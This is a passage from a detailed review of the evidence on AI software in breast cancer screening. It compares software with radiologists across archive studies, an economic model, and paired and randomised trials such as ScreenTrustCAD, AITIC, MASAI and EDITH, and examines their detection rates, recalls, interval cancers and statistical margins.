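In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, published one of the largest American comparisons of software with radiologists, using 26,693 ordinary digital mammograms and 4,824 examinations by tomosynthesis, or three-dimensional mammography. *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) reports that, on the ordinary digital mammograms, radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.6 percent and recalled 7.2 percent of women. The software sorts examinations into low, intermediate and elevated risk. When only elevated risk counted as a recall, its sensitivity was 74.4 percent and its recall rate was 14.0 percent. Counting intermediate risk as well raised its sensitivity to 94.0 percent and its recall rate to 41.8 percent.

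No other threshold would make the software perform as well as the radiologists. Raising the threshold to bring recalls down to 7.2 percent would lower sensitivity below 74.4 percent, and matching the radiologists' sensitivity would require a recall rate between 14 and 42 percent. The program was again Transpara, in nearly the same version as in Denmark. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because the study counted only cancers diagnosed within a year, and a woman was more likely to be diagnosed in that time if a radiologist had recalled her.

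Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, reports that the researchers were more hopeful and concluded that radiologists could probably trust the software's low-risk ratings. The software rated 58 percent of the digital mammograms as low risk, and its negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who had no cancer, was 99.9 percent.

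But a high negative predictive value is easy to achieve in screening. In the example, clearing all 10,000 women without looking at any images would achieve 99.2 percent. A better argument is that the cancers the software missed were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But the researchers had annual screening in mind, and a woman in Europe may wait two or three years before her next screening can find such a tumour.

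The breast screening unit in Derby tested a commercial program on new examinations as well as archived ones. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reports that the unit first used more than 23,000 past cases to calibrate the program and confirm that it performed well. From December 2023 to March 2024, the program then read 9,547 new examinations, and staff recorded its results but did not let them affect anyone's care. It flagged 13.6 percent of women. The unit's two readers usually flag 5 to 5.5 percent before discussion, which is a fairer comparison than the 3.2 percent they recalled after it. Readers reviewed the 1,135 cases that only the program had flagged and recalled one woman, who turned out to be healthy.

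The software also missed 8 of the 91 cancers that the readers found. Shama Puri and her colleagues in Derby called the software unsafe for clinical use. With so few cancers, the true miss rate could be from about 4 to 17 percent. A single human reader might not have done better, since the first readers in the study by Sharma and colleagues missed nearly 10 percent of the cancers found at screening. A programme should worry more that both human readers had flagged seven of the eight cancers the software missed, so these were probably not subtle cases.

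How much that matters depends on whether a human reader remains. If software had replaced one of the two readers in Derby, the other would still have flagged those seven women and sent them to arbitration, but if it had read alone, nobody would have flagged them. The false alarms would be a burden in either case. Since the archive test had gone well, Derby is a good argument for a period of silent reading on live images before any programme changes who reads its mammograms.

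### The economic case for having no readers

Software-only reading does badly in most of these studies, but it ranked first in an economic model. Hill and Roadevin (2026), in *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, simulated British women from their first invitation at 50 until death under four ways of reading mammograms. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. Except for deaths, the figures below are per woman invited and compared with two human readers.

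| Who reads | Change in cost | Change in QALYs | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | none | none | 1,545 |
| One person and software | −£31.07 | +0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two people and software | +£72.79 | +0.00023 | 1,491 |
| Software only | −£159.55 | +0.00009 | 1,535 |

Hill and Roadevin put the probability that software-only reading is the most cost-effective option at 100 percent, but this result reflects savings more than health gains. The estimated health gain is 0.00009 QALYs per woman, or about 47 minutes, with a confidence interval from a loss of seven hours to a gain of eight. At the model's value of £20,000 per QALY, losing seven hours is equivalent to about £15, compared with a saving of £160. Software alone would still be more cost-effective than double reading if each woman lost more than two days of healthy life. The model also has 29 more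 deaths per 100,000 women with software alone than with software and one reader, so it hardly supports removing the last reader on health grounds.

The saving depends on the cost of a reading, which Hill and Roadevin put at £25.11. That would pay for roughly 20 minutes of a radiologist's time at the average salary they use, whereas the typical Norwegian reading that Hovda and colleagues timed took less than half a minute. The British figure also reflects arbitration, workload and the use of temporary staff, so the two are not strictly comparable. But the software costs £5.91 per examination in the model, including running costs, and two one-minute readings would cost less than that in salary. If the true cost of a reading is close to what the Norwegian timings imply, most of the saving disappears.

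The accuracy figures come from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which software and radiologists read the same mammograms. Software alone found about 2 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists, yet in the model it finds 1.7 percent more at screening, and the reason is unclear. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, also reports that women were recalled after a consensus discussion, so people still weeded out false alarms after the software had flagged an examination. A programme without that discussion could have recall rates like those in Los Angeles or Derby. Each additional recall would cost at least £68 for an ultrasound, and often nearly £400 more for a biopsy.

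Hill and Roadevin also assume that software finds cancers at the same stages as readers do, with no more overdiagnosis, and that its performance never changes. They acknowledge both as limitations. The model in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* led to a different conclusion. Software alone missed fewer cancers than double reading, but it produced so many false alarms that total costs rose, and software-assisted reading was the best value.

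### The precedent of computer-aided detection

In the 1990s, companies developed an earlier kind of mammography software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. It relied on features that engineers specified by hand, whereas current programs learn them from images.

The early evidence came largely from selected old mammograms. In *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003), three radiologists reviewed 377 mammograms that had been read as normal or benign 9 to 24 months before a cancer diagnosis, and found that the cancer was visible on 177 of them. RSNA's *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate* (2004) announced that computer-aided detection could mark 71 percent of the cancers that two readers had missed.

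American clinics adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) without waiting for better evidence. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Food and Drug Administration approved CAD in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it for less than 5 percent of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74 percent of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

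In 2007, Fenton, Taplin and Carney published the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice, with 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics. At the clinics that adopted CAD, the cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), 32 percent more women were recalled with CAD, and 20 percent more had a biopsy. Overall accuracy was lower with CAD (AUC 0.871) than without it (0.919).

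The American College of Radiology (2007) objected that newer versions of computer-aided detection (CAD) might perform better. Lehman and colleagues tested this on 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without CAD, and their sensitivity was 85.3 percent with it and 87.3 percent without. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference to the results. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower with CAD, though the researchers advise caution about this subgroup.

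Their explanation is that a laboratory test measures whether the software marks a cancer, while a radiologist in a clinic has to pick that mark out from thousands of others. Even on the most optimistic estimate, computer-aided detection (CAD) would help find one additional cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

Even a good trial did not predict CAD's disappointing performance in routine use. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) tested CAD on 31,057 women in England, most of whose mammograms were read both by one reader with CAD and by two readers without it. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, compared with 199 for two readers, and recalled slightly more women. If CAD could replace a second reader in England, it should also have helped radiologists reading alone in the United States, but it did not. The readers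 in the trial may have used it more carefully than busy radiologists do in routine work.

Today's software is much better at finding cancers, so it won't necessarily repeat this failure, but the first American results are mixed. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) reports more cancers found and no rise in recalls across more than 100,000 tomosynthesis examinations. In a smaller study described by AuntMinnie, Ambinder and colleagues compared 24,520 women screened after a clinic introduced Transpara with 21,630 screened before, and found no significant change in detection or recalls. But with about five cancers per 1,000 women, the groups were too small to rule out a 25% rise or fall in detection.

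## Trials in which each mammogram is read both ways

A prospective paired trial reads each woman's mammogram by both the old and the new method when she comes for screening. Unlike in an archive study, women whom only the software flags can have further tests, and researchers don't have to guess what an arbiter would have decided. The women take little risk because they all still get ordinary double reading. But the trial doesn't detect cancers that neither method flags, so it can show which method finds more cancers, not what share of all cancers either one finds.

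### Stockholm: software as one of three readers

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of ScreenTrustCAD, the trial behind the British economic model. From April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and a program called Insight MMG each read the mammograms of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. The radiologists saw neither each other's verdict nor the software's. If any of the three readers flagged an examination, it went to arbitration, where two radiologists reviewed it with the software's marks on screen. The team recorded each verdict separately, so it could work out what every combination of readers would have found.

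| Who reads | Examinations flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers compared with two radiologists (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | |
| One radiologist and software | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 4% more (0 to 9% more) |
| Software alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more) |
| Two radiologists and software | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 8% more (4 to 11% more) |

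Replacing the second radiologist with the software increased the number of cancers detected by a net 11. The software flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and the second radiologist flagged eight that the first radiologist and the software missed. In all 19 cases the software had marked the place where a biopsy later confirmed cancer, so these were not the lucky flags that cast doubt on the Danish archive study.

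The evidence is borderline for Dembrower and colleagues' claim that one radiologist with software is superior to two radiologists. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 8 would occur about 5 percent of the time. The evidence that the combination is no worse is much stronger.

The non-inferiority margin was generous, allowing detection of 15 percent fewer cancers, or nine of the 60 in the example of 10,000 women. The investigators chose it because earlier research had found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15 percent lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. That is a weak justification, since programmes use double reading partly to make up for such differences. The margin hardly matters for one radiologist with software, because the confidence interval rules out almost any loss in detection. Software alone,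 however, would have passed with a 10 percent margin but failed with a 5 percent one.

"Software alone" still involved radiologists. Nobody would have read 94 percent of the examinations, but two radiologists discussed each of the 3,162 that the software flagged and dismissed 2,301 of them. The 47 percent drop in recalls, compared with reading by two radiologists, therefore depended on their decisions. The drop might be smaller in practice, because the radiologists discussing a flagged examination knew when both of their colleagues had passed it and seem to have been readier to dismiss it.

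*The AI-STREAM Study*, which reports a Korean trial, suggests what happens without arbitration. Breast specialists read the mammograms of 24,543 women without software and then again with it. They found 123 cancers the first time and 140 the second, though some of that gain may have come from looking twice. The software alone detected 5.2 cancers per 1,000 women, slightly more than the specialists' 5.0 without it, but would have recalled 6.25 percent of the women. In Stockholm, the software flagged a similar share, 5.7 percent, and arbitration reduced this to 1.5 percent.

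The Stockholm results support replacing one of two readers, at least with this software and with Philips machines, the only ones used in the trial. Lunit, which makes the software, helped fund the trial but had no role in its design or analysis. The team had used archived images to set the software's threshold, aiming to find 2 percent more cancers than two radiologists would, but found 4 percent more. Exceeding the target was harmless, but Dembrower and colleagues conclude that a screening programme may need to recalibrate its software once it is in use.

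### Córdoba: clearing examinations without a reader

The AITIC trial, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, tested the fourth of the five steps, in which low-risk examinations go unread. It included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who were screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the standard method, two radiologists read every examination without software. BiotechHunter's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* reproduces the trial's registered description of the alternative, in which Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and no radiologist read those that scored 7 or less. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help, and either could recall a woman.

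According to the Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the new method required 63.6 percent fewer readings. Its detection rate was 7.3 per 1,000, compared with 6.3 for the standard method, an increase of 15.2 percent (95 percent confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4). Recalls rose by 14.8 percent (9.0 to 20.6). OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* puts the non-inferiority margin at 5 percent, so the recall rate failed the test, because even the lower end of its interval is above the margin. However, Allegretto (2026), in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, and Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, both state that it passed.

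The extra recalls use up part of the time saved. For 10,000 women, 63.6 percent fewer readings would save about 212 hours at a minute per reading. The recall rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent, which means 70 more women recalled. If each recall takes an hour of a radiologist's time, the extra recalls would use up a third of the time saved.

#### What the unread examinations cost

The rise in detection is poor evidence that examinations can safely go unread, because the new method changed two things at once. It removed the readers from low-scoring examinations, which can only reduce detection, and gave them software support on high-scoring ones, which can increase it. The counts OncoDaily reports can help separate the two effects. The two methods together found 252 cancers, including 24 found only by standard reading and 54 found only by the new method. Of the 24, 11 were in examinations that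 the software had cleared and 13 were in examinations that two radiologists had read with the software's help.

Software support on the high-scoring examinations therefore found 54 additional cancers and missed 13 that would otherwise have been found, a net gain of 41. Leaving the other examinations unread missed 11 more. A programme could keep the gain and avoid those 11 misses by having people read the low-scoring examinations too, but it would then give up most of the time saved.

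*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an article by Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, compares 11 cancers missed with the software to 54 missed without it. The first figure leaves out 13 more that readers missed despite the software's help. The fair comparison, including them, is 24 against 54, which still clearly favours the new method as a whole.

The software cleared 19,917 examinations, so the miss rate among them was

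11 / 19,917 = 0.55 per 1,000, or about 1 in 1,800.

The upper bound, calculated in the same way as for a record without misses, is the rate at which the chance of 11 or fewer misses falls to 5 percent. This rate is 0.91 per 1,000, or about 1 in 1,100. Per 10,000 women screened, the loss is 3.5 cancers, with an upper bound of 5.8. A 20 percent margin on interval cancers would allow four extra misses in the example, so the estimate is just within the limit and the upper bound exceeds it. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase in interval cancers, because some of the 11 cancers would not have surfaced until the next screen.

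In the Córdoba trial, reading with AI missed 11 of the 198 cancers that standard reading found, or 5.6 percent. That is between the 2.2 percent missed in the Norwegian simulation and the 10 percent missed in the Malmö simulation, although Córdoba left a larger share of examinations unread than either.

Most of the 11 were probably hard to see. ScreenPoint Medical reports that 91 percent of them, or 10, were flagged by only one of the two radiologists. A single radiologist would have caught about six of the 11 on average. A programme that already sends low-risk examinations to one reader would therefore miss about six more cancers in 19,917 examinations, or 1 in 3,300, if it removed that reader.

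#### Two kinds of image

About 45 percent of the women had tomosynthesis, and the results differ considerably between the two kinds of image. The miss rates in the table are calculated from the reported numbers.

| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Readings | 62.1% fewer | 65.5% fewer |
| Cancer detection rate | up by 1.6 per 1,000 | stable |
| Recall rate | up by 1.3 percentage points | stable |
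| Cancers in unread examinations | 2 | 9 |
| Miss rate in unread examinations | 1 in 5,400 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 580 |

According to Veeva's registry entry, *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the programme assigned women to one type of machine or the other at random, so differences between the women probably don't explain the 9 to 2 split. If the true miss rates were equal, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3 percent of the time. Perhaps radiologists can find cancers in three-dimensional images that this version of the software misses. The overall rate of 1 in 1,800 describes neither group well. A programme that uses tomosynthesis should plan with the rate for tomosynthesis, which is about five times the rate for ordinary digital mammograms.

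OncoDaily reports 10 percent more invasive cancers with the new method but 35 percent more carcinomas in situ, which have not grown beyond the duct or lobule where they started and may never do so. A higher share of the invasive tumours were small, low grade and had not reached the lymph nodes. These differences could mean earlier diagnosis, more overdiagnosis or both.

#### How far the result carries

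AITIC is the most direct test so far of leaving examinations unread, because two radiologists working without the software read every examination that it cleared. In the year before the trial, by contrast, radiologists at the same unit could see the software's findings as they read. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that they found one cancer in 7,917 low-risk examinations. The rate in AITIC would predict four or five. Chance could explain the gap (a result this low would occur about 7 percent of the time), but readers may also search less carefully once they know that the software has rated an examination low risk. If so, any count of missed cancers that relies on such readers will make the software look safer than it is.

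An archive study could also have counted the 11 cancers that human readers found and the software cleared, but it could not have confirmed the 54 that only the new method found.

The trial involved only one screening unit, one manufacturer's machines and one version of one program, and it excluded women with implants or symptoms. It was open label, so the radiologists knew that the same images would be read a second way. If that made the radiologists reading without software less careful, they will have missed some cancers in the low-risk group, and the figure of 11 is too low. ScreenPoint Medical says that neither its American clearance nor its European certificate covers leaving examinations unread.

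AITIC, like any paired trial, cannot show whether the new method leaves more interval cancers, whereas a randomised trial such as MASAI can. A cancer registry can show how many women whose examinations the new method left unread are diagnosed with cancer before their next screen. That number is useful, but two radiologists also missed those cancers. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up in Stockholm, which can be used to estimate sensitivity.

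### Germany: what software adds to two readers, and what it misses

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) kept both human readers and added Transpara as a third. The study covered 15,356 women at the six sites of one German screening unit. Any examination that Transpara gave its top score of 10 went to arbitration, even if both radiologists had passed it.

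The two radiologists found 105 cancers and the software added 10, an increase of 9.5 percent. Adding the software also raised arbitrations from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838, or about 15 additional recalls for each additional cancer. In Stockholm, adding software to two radiologists led to fewer than five additional recalls for each additional cancer. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a Hungarian screening service with a similar figure. Experienced radiologists there reviewed 1,186 examinations that the software had flagged and two readers had cleared. They recalled 48 women, 11 of whom had cancer. A stricter threshold would have cut the reviews to 457 and missed only one of the 11 cancers.

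In the German study, nine of the 10 cancers that only the software found were invasive, and all nine were of a hormone-sensitive, usually slow-growing type. Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that this may raise concerns about overdiagnosis. The software missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many breast cancer drugs target.

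These misses are also relevant to the Córdoba study, because both studies used version 1.7 of Transpara. Four of the 13 cancers missed in the German study had scores of 7 or less, so under the Córdoba rule nobody would have read those examinations. That is 2.6 per 10,000 women screened, close to the 3.5 in Córdoba. One of the four was a carcinoma in situ, and the other three were triple-negative, with scores of 2, 6 and 7.

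Three cancers are too few to establish a pattern, and across all the faster-growing types, the software found 35 of 40 cancers while the average radiologist found 36. But these three are a good reason to report the type and grade of every cancer found in a low-risk group, as well as the number of cancers, because a miss rate of 1 in 1,800 would be much more worrying if most of the missed cancers were aggressive.

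## Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, each woman gets only one kind of reading, so the trial can compare interval cancers between groups, which a paired trial cannot do. MASAI, which enrolled women in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022, was the first randomised trial of modern software in breast screening. It tested triage, the third of the five steps.

### How MASAI divided the work

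*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial in Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 opted out. After staff had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with software. The radiologists knew which method each woman was assigned, but the women did not. The trial had no exclusion criteria, so it included women with implants, whom the London and Córdoba studies left out.

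In the software arm, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists turned on the marks after looking at the images without them. The software added an extra flag to the top 1 percent of examinations. Radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they did not recall 61 percent of them.

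In MASAI, radiologists could see the score before they opened the images. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, the trial's first report, that this was deliberate. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms at low scores, knowing that cancer is rare there, and to search harder at a score of 10, knowing that it is common. They were trying to make use of the software's influence, whereas other designs hide the score to prevent automation bias.

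### Where the 44 percent comes from

The software arm needed 44.2 percent fewer readings. The published counts give this figure if each arbitration is counted as two readings, because two radiologists take part.

| | Software arm | Double reading arm |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Second readings | 3,800 (score of 10) and 368 (no score) | 52,872 |
| Readings in arbitration | 4,046 | 3,916 |
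| Sum | 61,257 | 109,660 |
| Total reported | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Almost all the saving comes from the 92 percent of women in the software arm who had no second reading. The 368 examinations without a score, mostly software failures, went to two readers. At 0.7 percent, they were too few to matter, but a much larger share would have made the two arms more alike and the non-inferiority test easier to pass.

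The arbitration rate hardly changed, at 3.8 percent of examinations with software and 3.7 percent without. In London, where software replaced the second reader, arbitrations rose by half because the software's results often differed from the remaining reader's. Under triage, most examinations have only one reader, so there are no conflicting readings to arbitrate.

Nobody timed the readings, but if each took a minute, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 807 hours. The software arm also had 83 more recalls. If each took an hour, they would use up a tenth of that saving, compared with a third in Córdoba.

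### More cancers at screening

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the software arm and 262 in the other arm, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The increase was 29 percent, with a confidence interval of 9 to 51 percent. The numbers of false alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765.

The gain was smaller at first, when Lång and colleagues counted 20 percent more cancers with software among the first 80,000 women. Subtracting their counts from the final ones leaves roughly 94 cancers with software and 59 without among the last 26,000 women, or 57 percent more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it. Chance is also a reasonable explanation, since a change this large would occur about one time in six without any learning.

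The extra cancers included 53 invasive ones and 23 carcinomas in situ. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The software arm had 16 triple-negative cancers and the other arm had 6. Hernström and colleagues stress that low-grade carcinomas in situ, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade 1, and both arms had about the same number of invasive tumours larger than 20 mm (44 and 48). As in Córdoba, overdiagnosis could explain part of the gain in detection.

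### Interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers over two years, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026.

| | Software arm | Double reading arm |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software arm had 0.88 times as many interval cancers (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The data are compatible with a range from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more, or from six fewer to three more per 10,000 women. The upper limit is narrowly inside the 20 percent margin, so triage was non-inferior. With 84 interval cancers in the software arm instead of 82, the upper limit would have been 1.21 and the trial would not have shown non-inferiority.

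Lång and colleagues had expected a trial of 100,000 women to have at least 80 percent power, but MASAI would have had only about a one in four chance of success if triage with this software and double reading were equally good. Its success is therefore modest evidence that triage is at least as good as double reading, and fairly good evidence that it isn't much worse.

The trial is not evidence of the 12 percent reduction reported in headlines, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance 41 percent of the time if the methods were equal. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the difference non-significant, but ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on the journal's announcement, presents it as a finding.

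The claim about aggressive and advanced cancers is also weaker than it sounds. The software arm had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), larger than 20 mm (38 against 48) or of a faster-growing type (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues did not test these differences statistically. Even the largest difference, in faster-growing cancers, would have a confidence interval running from about half as many to 8 percent more. All three differences are reassuring, but a larger trial should check them.

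The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but overdiagnosis could account for part of it, because finding a harmless cancer at screening also raises sensitivity. The software arm had 76 more cancers at screening and only 11 fewer between screens, or 65 more in total, although randomisation should have given both arms about the same number of cancers. Some of the 65 may be due to chance. Without the software, the others would have been found at a later screen or never. If all 65 were harmless, excluding them would reduce the software arm's sensitivity to 273 out of 355, or 76.9 percent, which is closer to the 73.8 percent of double reading.

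The next screening round can help distinguish between these explanations. If the software led to earlier diagnosis, fewer cancers should remain to be found among the women in that arm. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that further studies would follow the women through future rounds.

### The reader who stayed

Like the Córdoba trial, MASAI changed two things at once. It removed the second reader from most examinations and gave the remaining readers scores and marks. This help probably made up for the lost reader, but the trial can't show how large either effect was. Two readers with the same help might have found even more cancers.

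MASAI also kept a human reader on every examination. ecancer quotes Jessie Gommers, first author of the final results, as saying that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". The trial therefore supports removing the second reader from most examinations, but it did not test removing the only remaining reader.

The first report does give a count that bears on the last reader. Among the first 40,000 women in the software arm, cancers found at screening were distributed like this:

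| Score | Women | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If nobody had read the examinations with scores of 1 to 7, the programme would have missed six of its 244 cancers, or 1.5 per 10,000 women screened, and avoided two thirds of its remaining readings. That is about one missed cancer per 5,100 unread examinations, close to the 1 in 5,400 found in Córdoba for ordinary digital mammograms with the same cut-off. Because the estimate is based on only six cancers, the upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 2,600.

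This count is probably too low, because it includes only cancers in women whom a single radiologist recalled after seeing the software's low-risk rating. The radiologists also had information that the software lacked. Of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 had reported a symptom such as a lump. A programme that leaves examinations unread would need someone to act on the symptoms women report at the appointment.

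#### One hospital, one product

Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit in Malmö read all the images, which came from a single model of GE machine. Most were experienced, and those with less than two years in breast imaging could not read alone. Swedish programmes recall few women, about 2 percent in this trial, while the English centres in the study by Sharma and colleagues recalled 3.8 percent. A busy unit with less experienced staff might have more trouble with single reading.

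The software has changed too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of Transpara, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one, so more of these cancers would have two readers under MASAI's rules. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, which doesn't suggest that the update would reduce them. Lång and colleagues are keeping the MASAI images to test later versions against the known outcomes.

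#### A late alarm

MASAI's safety monitoring would be too weak for a programme that removes readers permanently. The investigators planned one safety analysis, after 80,000 women, and could halt the trial if detection in the software arm fell to 3 per 1,000, against an expected 5. Detection could therefore have fallen by a third without triggering a halt. They extracted the data for it in September 2022, less than three months before enrolment ended. The clinic monitored its overall recall rate throughout, since a fall might have meant that radiologists were missing cancers, but that rate combined both arms, so a change in one arm would have looked smaller than it was.

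### EDITH: two ways to remove a reader

The British trial EDITH should provide firmer evidence on the second reader. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 sites, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. According to its ISRCTN registration, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), the trial will include 660,000 women, about six times as many as MASAI.

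EDITH randomises clinic days, so everyone who attends a centre on the same day gets the same kind of reading. There are three arms of about 220,000 women:

- Two people read each examination without software.
- One person reads each examination and software acts as the second reader.
- Software scores each examination first. One person reads those with a low score and two read those with a high score, and all of them know the software's rating. The highest scores always go to arbitration.

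A person reads every examination in all three arms, and at least two people make the final decision about cancer. The trial can therefore compare the second and third of the five steps with double reading in the same population, but it won't test having no person read an examination.

The trial randomly assigns each centre one approved product. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports that there are five products. The overall result therefore depends less on a single company than MASAI's did, but it averages over products that may differ. With equal shares, each product would cover about 44,000 women per arm, fewer than in MASAI, so EDITH could not show with confidence that any one product leaves no more interval cancers. Near the end, researchers will run the participating companies' products on stored images from the trial to see which works best with each make of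 machine. That comparison will have the usual weaknesses of archive studies.

Women whose images the software can't process get double reading, but the analysis still counts them in the arm they were assigned to. The result will therefore reflect what a programme would get in practice, including the software's failures. Each centre has a short set-up phase before the trial proper. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), two people read as usual during this phase but may also take the software's result into account. This lets staff find technical faults and get used to the software, but it is not the silent reading that exposed the problems at the Derby unit, which is one of the registered centres.

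#### What EDITH has to show

EDITH has two main outcomes, detection and recall, and requires superiority on detection. Its ISRCTN registration defines a meaningful gain as one more cancer detected per 1,000 women, the same difference as in MASAI's first report. With 220,000 women per arm and the rates in the example of 10,000 women, an ordinary superiority test would have over 95 percent power to detect such a gain, before allowing for similarities among women screened on the same day. The registration can also be read as requiring proof that the gain is at least 1 per 1,000. Under that reading, the trial would fail more often than not even if the true gain were 1.4 per 1,000, as in MASAI's final count.

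Superiority is a strange requirement if the purpose is to save readings, because a method that found as many cancers as double reading with half the readings would not meet it. But Zhang reports that the health service will change its practice if the evidence shows that the new method is as safe and effective as the current one, which is a non-inferiority standard.

The software arms may have at most 2 more recalls per 1,000 women. The investigators agreed this margin with patient representatives, as good practice requires. The margin is strict, because at the 3.8 percent recall rate of the English centres cited above, an arm would need an observed increase below about 0.9 per 1,000 to pass. MASAI's increase was 1.5 per 1,000 and Córdoba's was about 7.

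Interval cancers are a secondary outcome in EDITH but may be its most valuable result. Each arm has more than the 154,000 to 196,000 women needed to rule out a 20 percent increase in interval cancers if the methods are equally good, although randomising whole clinic days offsets some of this advantage in size. Unlike MASAI, EDITH could rule out such an increase even if the software is only as good as the second reader.

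The trial's ISRCTN entry gives November 2028 as the end of enrolment and July 2029 as the end of the study, but enrolment started half a year later than the May 2026 date listed there. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) says enrolment will take three years, which would mean it ends in late 2029. Results on detection and recall are therefore likely in 2029 or 2030. Results on interval cancers require three years of follow-up after the last woman's screen, so they can't be complete before late 2031 and may take until 2033. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

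### PRISM, and a trial of the last reader

The largest American trial, PRISM, will test adding software rather than removing a reader, because most American mammograms already have only one reader. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence in breast* says the trial will examine whether software helps radiologists read more accurately and avoid unnecessary recalls. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Launches First Large Randomized Trial of AI in Mammography Screening*, it will randomly assign about 400,000 mammograms to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist with software, and the radiologist will always decide.

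PRISM isolates how much software helps a lone reader, which MASAI could not do, but it does not remove any readers. AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint’s AI software to be tested in $16M trial* reports that PRISM uses Transpara and will run in five states, so it will also show how Transpara, which MASAI also used, performs with other radiologists and other women.

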